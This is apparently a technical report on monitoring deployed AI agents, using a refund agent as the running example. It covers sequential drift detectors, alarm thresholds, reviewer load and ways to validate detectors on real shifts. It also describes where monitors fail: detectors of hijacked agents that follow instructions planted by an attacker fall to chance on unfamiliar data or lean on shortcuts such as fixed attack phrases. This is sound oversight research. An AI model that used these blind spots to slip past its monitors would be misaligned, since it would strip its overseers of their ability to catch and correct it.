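Different kinds of detectors miss different changes, so an operator will want several. If five detectors each have a 1% false-positive rate and any one of them can flag an action, the combined rate can reach 5%, or about 500 mistaken flags a day at 10,000 actions a day. The Bonferroni correction limits each detector to 0.2%, which keeps the combined rate at or below 1% however their errors overlap. The Šidák correction allows 0.201% each, but it assumes that the detectors' errors are independent, and the gain is too small to justify that assumption.

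If five martingales share a 1% limit on the probability of a false alarm, each should raise an alarm when its wealth reaches 500 instead of 100. If wealth doubles with every shifted observation, the higher threshold delays the alarm by two or three observations.

Averaging the five wealths and stopping when the average reaches 100 lets moderate evidence from several detectors add up, but *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) warns that this can break the guarantee when the martingales use different scores. Each game is fair to a gambler who sees only its own p-values, but one who sees all five could use one game to decide when to leave another. Giving each wealth its own threshold avoids this problem.

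The shop can also use one detector to check another's flags. Suppose a language-model judge reviews the 109 daily flags and confirms 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the mistaken ones. About 8 correct and 5 mistaken flags remain, so most now deserve attention. The improvement is smaller if both detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a design of this kind for detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. A small classifier reads the internal activity of Google's Gemini model and decides the clear cases. It passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a separate language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either part alone, although the error bars were wide. It cost about a fiftieth as much as using the language model on every prompt. As with other two-stage checks,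 cases that the small classifier confidently gets wrong never reach the language model.

### A change in one group of customers

Suppose business customers make 2% of the shop's requests, and the agent's error rate on those requests jumps from 2% to 22% after a change to their contracts. The overall error rate rises only from 2% to 2.4%, which could easily pass for an ordinary fluctuation.

Li's experiments show the same effect. The monitor kept a separate wealth for every combination of topic and quality measure, 30 in one dataset. When quality fell mildly on one measure in one topic, this monitor detected the drop whether the expensive judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items, while a version that pooled the topics never did.

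Splitting the stream into groups can require only a few more observations to raise an alarm. With 20 groups and a shared 1% limit, each group's threshold is 2,000 instead of 100. If each shifted observation doubles the wealth, the affected group needs four or five more observations to reach the higher threshold. Waiting for them is the bigger problem, since a group that sends five requests a week could take weeks to supply enough evidence.

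The shop should choose its groups, for example by country, product or type of contract, before it looks at the results. If someone searches the data for the group that looks worst and tests only that one, the calculation no longer limits false alarms.

### From an alarm to a response

A martingale alarm is evidence that something has changed, but the shop still has to decide what to do. Hennhöfer and colleagues deliberately leave that decision out of their software. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible sources of a shift in a deployed language model, including its prompts, the model itself, the retrieval system, the tools and the policy, and each source needs a different repair.

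A shift in scores can come from the monitor rather than the agent. If a language model judges the agent's work, lower scores could mean worse work or a stricter judge. To tell which, Li has the judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of 200 items that people have already scored. Since the items never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. With this check, Li's system detected an unannounced change of judge model in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other.

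But the check has to be fast enough. With only 50 items and less frequent re-scoring, the system wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 48 of the 60 runs in which Li had made the judge artificially harsher.

The response can become stronger as the evidence grows. With a betting test, the shop can set its levels using Ville's inequality:

| Wealth reaches | Response | Chance of ever getting there without a shift |
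|---|---|---|
| 10 | Log the change and re-check policies, permissions and tool versions | At most 10% |
| 100 | Ask a person to investigate | At most 1% |
| 1,000 | Withdraw the agent's authority to pay without approval | At most 0.1% |

These levels are a starting point. If each wrong action is costly, the shop should withdraw the agent's authority earlier, since it can easily lift an approval requirement after an afternoon. An explicit reason to stop, such as an account hold, should block the payment without waiting for the wealth to grow.

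*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) gives an example of a mild response. Its monitor checks each step a programming agent chooses before the step runs, and if it finds a drift in behaviour, it requests a correction from a separate adviser. *Recursive Governance* (2026) uses a soft flag and a hard flag for agents that drift. In its simulation, ten ordinary agents stayed within bounds and all seven altered ones got hard flags. The alterations were large and no agent got a soft flag, so the test doesn't show whether the soft flag is useful.

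For single actions, the shop can compare the expected loss with the cost of a review. About 8% of the flags in the opening example are correct. If a wrong refund loses the full amount, the expected loss is about $15 on a flagged $180 refund and about $1.65 on a flagged $20 refund. A review costs $3, so a person should check the larger refund, and the agent can log and pay the smaller one.

### The load on reviewers

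Reviewing 109 flags at five minutes each takes about nine hours, more than one person's working day, and around eight of those hours go on mistaken flags. A tired reviewer may start approving everything, which adds delay but no protection. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite computer security as a warning. Analysts there face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important signals among the false positives, and 71% of the staff in security operations centres report burnout.

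Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk of each deployment, so an agent that summarises meetings gets less monitoring than one that checks loan applications. They also note that reviewers need to know the field to judge whether an unusual decision was defensible. For the refund agent, a flag should therefore include the precedent, the new request and the facts that differ, so that the supervisor does not have to search for them.

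If there are still more flags than the reviewers can handle, the shop has to raise the threshold, improve the detector or give the agent less to do. A growing queue is dangerous if the agent treats silence as approval. A payment waiting for review should stay unpaid until someone answers.

### When new cases become normal

Standard conformal martingales rank each new score against everything seen so far, including cases from after a shift. If the reference pool holds 1,000 ordinary scores and a fault then produces scores higher than all of them, the first faulty case has a p-value near 0. After 1,000 faulty cases have joined the pool, new ones have an average p-value of about 0.25, so each is much weaker evidence of a shift. Liu and colleagues call this test-time contamination and avoid it by comparing every case with a fixed reference set.

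A fixed reference set becomes outdated. Leong recommends a rolling reference window for long deployments whose ordinary traffic slowly changes, but if nobody checks the window, a fault will eventually become part of the reference too. The shop can reduce this risk by keeping the old reference in use while it collects a new one, and switching only after someone has audited a random sample from the new period.

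An alarm comes later than the shift, so some cases just before the alarm may already be faulty and need to stay out of the precedents. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) describes a method that estimates when the change began and gives a range of plausible starting points. If the alarm comes on Thursday and the range runs from Monday to Wednesday, the shop should set aside all cases since Monday, including the agent's own approvals, until someone has reviewed them.

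Each new reference period also restarts the betting. If the gambler starts each month with a wealth of 1 and the alarm threshold stays at 100, the chance of a false alarm over a year can reach 12%. Raising the threshold to 1,200 keeps that chance to at most 1%.

A reviewed case can go into the precedent store once someone with the right authority confirms the decision and records the facts behind it. Adding it to the detector's reference set needs more caution. If a supervisor approves a refund despite a hold, the decision is a valid precedent, but the approval doesn't make holds any more common.

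Reviewers mostly see flagged cases, so adding all of their decisions to the reference set would make unusual cases too common in it. With 1,000 ordinary cases and 100 reviewed unusual ones, the next equally unusual case could have a p-value of up to 9%, and a 1% threshold would not flag it. The reference set should instead be a random sample of all recent traffic, in which flagged cases appear only as often as they occur.

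## How can these detectors be validated against real shifts?

Researchers have tested most detectors for agents on changes they made themselves, such as adding a fault to a simulation or having a language model rewrite a step, so they know exactly what changed and when. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) points out that real data streams rarely come with that information, so it is often impossible to tell whether an alarm on real data was right. For the same reason, tests of drift detectors rely almost entirely on synthetic data, according to *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026).

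A shop that wants to test a detector for its refund agent has four sources of test cases:

| Source | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Injected faults | The detector reacts to a known fault, after a delay the tester can measure exactly | Whether real changes leave the same evidence |
| Matched pairs that differ in one deciding fact | The detector reacts to that fact and not to the wording | How often the fact changes in practice |
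| Historical logs split by date | The detector works on real traffic, including its harmless changes | Which change caused an alarm |
| Replayed incidents | The detector would have flagged a failure that really happened | Failures nobody noticed, and false alarms on ordinary days |

### Faults that suit the detector

Researchers who design a fault to test detectors also decide what evidence it leaves. In OOD-RL-Bench, for example, Mittag and colleagues expected distance and density detectors to be almost perfect at catching readings that jump to a new range, but to miss readings that arrive late. A detector's average score therefore depends partly on how many of the chosen faults are ones it can easily catch.

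The refund shop could make the same mistake if its team builds a detector that compares policy version numbers and tests it by changing the version number in 50 records. The detector will catch all 50, which shows only that the code runs. If the head of refunds announces a new rule by email and nobody updates the version number, the detector will miss the change, and this kind of test would not reveal that.

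Cerqueira and colleagues make the data more realistic by putting artificial changes into real streams. They shuffle each stream to break up any unknown changes it already contains, then alter it from a random point onwards, for example by swapping two of the labels. They also choose each detector's settings on six datasets and test it on the seventh, so they never tune a detector on the data used to judge it. However, shuffling removes weekly and seasonal cycles, which are a common source of false alarms, so a detector that raises no false alarms on a shuffled stream may still raise them in a shop.

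### Pairs that differ in one fact

Matched pairs let the tester control what changes between two requests. One pair might repeat the headphones request with and without an account hold. Another might keep the facts and change only the wording, as in case D. The detector gets credit for the first pair only if it flags the request with the hold and passes the one without it, so a detector that flags everything scores zero on that pair.

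Good pairs are hard to write. The first set Frias wrote by hand failed a design check because two groups of sentences that should have had the same average word overlap with the originals had averages of 0.72 and 0.52. Software teams may not write such pairs at all. Frias examined four test suites for components that compare texts by similarity, and none contained two texts with similar wording and opposite decisions.

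### Why the test needs a different author

The repair in Frias's audit scored 0.750 on the project's own texts but 0.533 on texts from a separate writing session. Such drops are a general problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a much larger one in detectors that look for agents following instructions planted by an attacker. The study used two collections of agent runs. A language model wrote the 12,536 runs in AgentDrift, while AgentDojo contains recordings of commercial models working through simulated office, travel and banking tasks.

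Five detectors trained on AgentDrift had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 on AgentDojo, no better than chance. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the hijacked runs were detectable.

A detector can score almost perfectly on AgentDrift or AgentDojo without learning how a hijacked agent behaves, because of how the two collections were built. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appears in 74% of harmless runs but in fewer than 5% of hijacked ones. AgentDojo's attacks reuse five fixed phrases, and searching for those phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998.

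A language-model judge trained on neither collection scored 0.930 on AgentDojo. The judge takes the user's request and the agent's actions as input and classifies each action by whether it serves the request. The score may be somewhat inflated, because Meta, which wrote the judge's prompt, had already evaluated that prompt on AgentDojo.

Detectors of machine-written text have the same weakness. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard classifier on peer reviews and got an AUROC of 1.000 on new reviews but 0.533 on a benchmark with ten kinds of text. Another of their classifiers kept an AUROC of 0.920 on an unfamiliar benchmark but caught only 4.2% of the machine-written texts at a 1% false-positive rate, a failure that AUROC alone would not have shown.

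The shop should therefore get its test text from customers or from people who did not tune the detector. If a language model writes the test text, both the model and the prompt should differ from those used to write the tuning text.

Testing detectors on unfamiliar tools matters as well as testing them on unfamiliar text. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool's name at test time, the AUROC of a detector that reads sequences of tool calls fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A simpler detector that never used tool names kept its AUROC of 0.830. The sequence detector had looked clearly better when all the tools were familiar, so a team that often replaces its tools would have chosen the wrong detector if it had tested only on familiar ones. Hiding some of the names at random during training kept the sequence detector's false-positive rate between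 5% and 7%.

### How users' prompts really change

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) is the largest study of naturally occurring shifts in language-model use. Its framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum grouped the English conversations by date, by place, and by type of user, which they defined by how early someone started using the service and how much they wrote.

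For each comparison, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model. One learned from prompts that a developer could have had before the shift. The other, which they call the oracle, learned from prompts belonging to the same period, place or group as the test. GPT-4o then judged which copy answered 100 test prompts better. They repeated this in 192 settings with three base models:

| What differed | Similarity of the two sets of prompts | Lost to the oracle | Won against the oracle |
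|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

MAUVE measures the similarity of two collections of text by comparing their embeddings. Scores run from 0 to 1, and random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

The abstract reports a "73% average loss", which is the average share of comparisons that the first copy lost, not a 73% fall in accuracy. This share varied widely between rows. In the comparisons by date, the first copy lost 44%. About 16% were ties, so two equally good models would each have lost 42%. The gap is small partly because the oracle for a given month also trained on all the earlier months, so only a fraction of its training data was new.

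The results by type of user are harder to interpret. Prompts from different types of user differed less than prompts from different dates, yet the first copy almost never won. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often send the same template repeatedly, so the oracle may have trained on near-copies of some test prompts. Even so, these results are a reason not to judge the harm of a shift by its size. In the comparisons by date, however, both the difference between prompts and the losses grew as the dates got further apart.

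LENS tests models, but its dated prompts could also test detectors. A tester could fit a detector on the first three months of prompts and run it on the rest to measure how well it handles changes of subject and style. This test would not cover cases B and C, because WildChat has no account records or company policies.

### Other benchmarks of real change

Earlier benchmarks used real shifts in other kinds of data. WILDS, from 2021, collected datasets whose test cases come from hospitals, cameras or regions absent from the training data. Wild-Time, from 2022, used test cases from dates absent from the training data. Both mainly measure whether a model stays accurate, so a tester has to add the detector and its alarms.

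Newer work tests detectors directly. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) compares ten of them on 16 datasets, including real data streams from the INSECTS collection with marked drift points. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) applies classifiers trained on one collection of aerial images to another. The classifiers' accuracy fell, and most detectors detected the shift more reliably as the window of recent images grew. One statistical test did well even with the smallest window, which would let it detect shifts sooner in use.

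The simplest way for a company to get real shifts is to split its own log by date. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports one log in which 1,524 message templates were known at the cut-off between training and test data, and another 1,222 appeared only afterwards. A random split would have put many of those later templates into the training data and made the test too easy.

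### Two changes in deployed systems

In March 2023, developers using GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface noticed that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style, though OpenAI had announced no update. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that no production monitor raised an alert and that the change was discovered through developer forums after about 168 hours. That is exactly a week, so the figure is probably a rough estimate.

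A monitor could have caught this sooner. Suppose a developer had been sending GPT-4 the same borderline request 20 times a day, and the change raised its approval rate from 60% to 80%. After four days, the developer would have had 80 new answers to compare with 80 old ones, enough to detect such a change about four times out of five. Only a developer who saved answers from before the change could run that test now.

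*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) documents a gradual change in the failure rate of Zara, an agent that conducts job interviews by video, using human ratings of 2,611 real interviews from March to August 2026. The smoothed estimate of critical failures rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% around 9 May, then fell to 2.5% by August. Most of these failures were audio and video drifting out of sync. The cause is uncertain because engineers released a new version on 12 April and the share of interviews for software jobs also rose that spring.

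Zhang and Esposito did not test a detector, but someone with access to Zara's logs could use the dated ratings to check whether one would have raised an alarm in April. Differences between reviewers would complicate that test. One reviewer who joined on 21 May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague. The agent appeared not to improve in the raw scores, but the adjusted scores showed steady improvement. A detector that used the raw average could therefore raise an alarm because a reviewer was stricter, even if the agent had not got worse. Zhang and Esposito recommend that at least one reviewer score part of every batch and that two reviewers score some of the same cases.

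### Replaying an incident

An incident makes a useful test only if the detector gets the information that existed at the time. *Diviner* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating failures in large computing infrastructure, lists what to keep, including the original alert, saved tool replies, and the versions of the model, configuration and workflow then in use. For the refund agent, the list should also include the policy, the account record and the precedent store. If the shop saves only the latest account record, a replay of a payment made at 10:00 will include a hold that the fraud team added at 10:02, and the detector will get credit for using information that wasn't available at 10:00.

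Even with good records, replay can't recover evidence that nobody saved, or reproduce delays and permission checks in live systems. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to rerun an agent's past investigations with a new model while feeding it the old tool replies. If the new model calls a tool that the old one never used, there is no saved reply to give it. A detector that only reads the log avoids this problem.

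A test set of incidents also needs ordinary cases to measure false alarms. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilds publicly reported agent failures as experiments, each with a matched control, to test whether the suspected cause contributed to the harm. It cites a registry of 487 agent records, 92 of which are safety failures without an attacker. Those 92 are the natural place to look for agents that followed an outdated precedent.

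### What tests on agents' own logs have found

No published study appears to have run a novelty detector on a deployed agent's logs and checked its alarms against dated changes in policies, tools or permissions. One obstacle is access to production records. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) left out such records from its industrial partners, partly because the partners could not share them. It used synthetic scenarios based on a few named incidents instead.

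The tests closest to validation on real shifts use recorded runs from experiments. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) combined several signs of unusual behaviour in two sets of coding-agent runs and got an AUROC of 0.747 on one and 0.653 on the other. A version that looked only at the last ten transitions scored 0.825 and 0.590. Dubey's 2,823 runs all used live agents and real tools, but they were also experiments, and a monitor fitted to one model did no better than chance on another. All these tests check whether a run went wrong, so an agent that smoothly repeats an outdated refund decision could pass every one of them.

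### Which shifts do damage

If a test counts every alarm on changed data as a success, a detector can score well by reacting to harmless changes. The shop can avoid this by checking which past changes were harmful before it looks at any alarms. It takes a random sample of decisions from before and after each change, has a supervisor judge them by the rules in force when each decision was made, and compares the error rates. If the agent made 4 mistakes in 200 decisions before the refund window changed and 20 in 200 afterwards, the change did damage. If it made only 6 in 200 afterwards, the sample would be too small to tell.

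The shop should then report, for each detector, the share of damaging shifts it caught and the share of harmless ones that set it off. An alarm about a harmless shift takes up reviewers' time without preventing any damage.

When the right answer changes but the requests do not, as in case C, any detector that reads only the requests has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes a review of work that ran into this limit with TabPFN, a model that predicts from tables of data. When the inputs changed, a test using only the model's predictions beat two earlier methods, and reading the model's internal activity brought no advantage.

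A test report should list the fields each detector could read, because a detector that reads the policy version has an easier task than one that reads only the customer's message.

### When the right answers arrive late

A typical rating of Zara arrived about seven days after the interview. A refund agent could easily face a similar delay. If it handles 1,000 requests a day and 8% fall outside the new refund window but inside the old one, it would pay about 560 wrong refunds before the first audit results arrived a week later. Complaints wouldn't help, since customers seldom complain about money they should not have received.

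Auditing a small random sample on the same day works much better. With 30 requests a day, the chance of catching at least one affected request on the first day is 1 − 0.92³⁰, or about 92%, if the auditor knows the new policy. Until labels arrive, a detector can also monitor the inputs and the agent's decisions. Cerqueira and colleagues note that such methods assume a change in these suggests worse performance.

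In a test on old logs, the detector should receive each label on the date it originally arrived. Otherwise the test lets the detector use labels it would not yet have in deployment. Recent cases without a label should count as unknown, because treating them as correct would make the agent look reliable just after a change.

### A proposed protocol

What follows is a proposal. Parts of it come from the studies above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

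1. **Freeze everything first.** Pick changes from the company's change log, without looking at alarms. For each one, fix the detector, its thresholds and the precedent store as they stood before the change took effect.
2. **Select the hard cases.** Among the requests that each change affects, keep those that embedding similarity passes as familiar. Add unaffected requests from the same days, including some with unusual wording that a precedent still covers.
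3. **Give every system the same false-alarm budget.** If similarity alone may flag 1% of ordinary requests, similarity combined with a new detector may also flag only 1% in total.
4. **Record the delay.** Count the hours, the requests and the wrong actions between the start of the change and the first correct alarm.
5. **Run the detector silently.** Let it read live traffic and log what it would have flagged, while the agent carries on as usual. Audit a random sample of the requests it passed as well as those it flagged.

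The choice of ordinary cases in the second step can greatly change the results. At a 2% attack rate, one detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had a precision of 11.7% when all the other runs were plainly harmless, but only 3.9% when they were all harmless but looked suspicious.

The third step stops a new detector from looking useful just because it raises more flags. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) applies the same principle to three stream detectors by setting each alarm level so that at most 5% of streams without a shift trigger a false alarm. The shop also has to report results on all its shifts, not just the hard ones. Suppose similarity alone catches 12 of 40 shifts. Sharing the budget means similarity needs a stricter threshold, so the combined system might catch only 10 of those 12 but also 15 of the 28 that similarity missed, for a total of 25 to compare fairly with the original 12.

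For the fourth step, the shop needs to decide in advance which alarms count. Cerqueira and colleagues accept an alarm if it comes within

dₛ − δ_pre ≤ alarm ≤ dₑ + δ_max

where dₛ and dₑ are the start and end of the change, δ_pre allows for early signs, and δ_max is the longest acceptable delay. Several alarms about the same change count once in their measure of how many changes a detector caught. Their average delay leaves out missed changes, so it needs to appear beside the number missed. Otherwise a detector that catches one obvious change within an hour looks better than one that catches ten within a day.

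Silent running provides the best evidence about false alarms, because the traffic is real and current. It can't show what will happen once the detector starts stopping the agent. For example, customers whose refunds stall may write again in different words, which changes the traffic the detector sees.

### How many shifts are enough?

A detector that misses 10% of shifts has a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching n independent shifts in a row, which is 5.2% for 28 shifts and 4.7% for 29. If the shop's detector catches all 29, the shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 10% of such shifts. If it misses one, the shop needs 46 shifts to make the same claim. Showing that it misses fewer than 5% takes 59 shifts with no misses, and showing fewer than 1% takes 299.

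The shifts have to be independent. If the shorter refund window affects 2,000 requests and the detector flags them all, that counts as one shift. The 29 shifts also have to be a fair sample of the shifts the claim is about, so catching 29 policy changes doesn't show whether the detector would catch changes in a payment tool.

Collecting 29 real shifts can take years. In a little over five months, Zara had three production releases that could affect its behaviour. At that rate, 29 releases would take more than four years, and the agent would be a different system by the end. Several companies could pool their shifts to reach 29 sooner, but the result would describe the detector's performance across all of them and might not hold for any one company. A company with only five shifts can still run the test, as long as it reports that a detector that catches all five could still miss up to 45%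 of such shifts.
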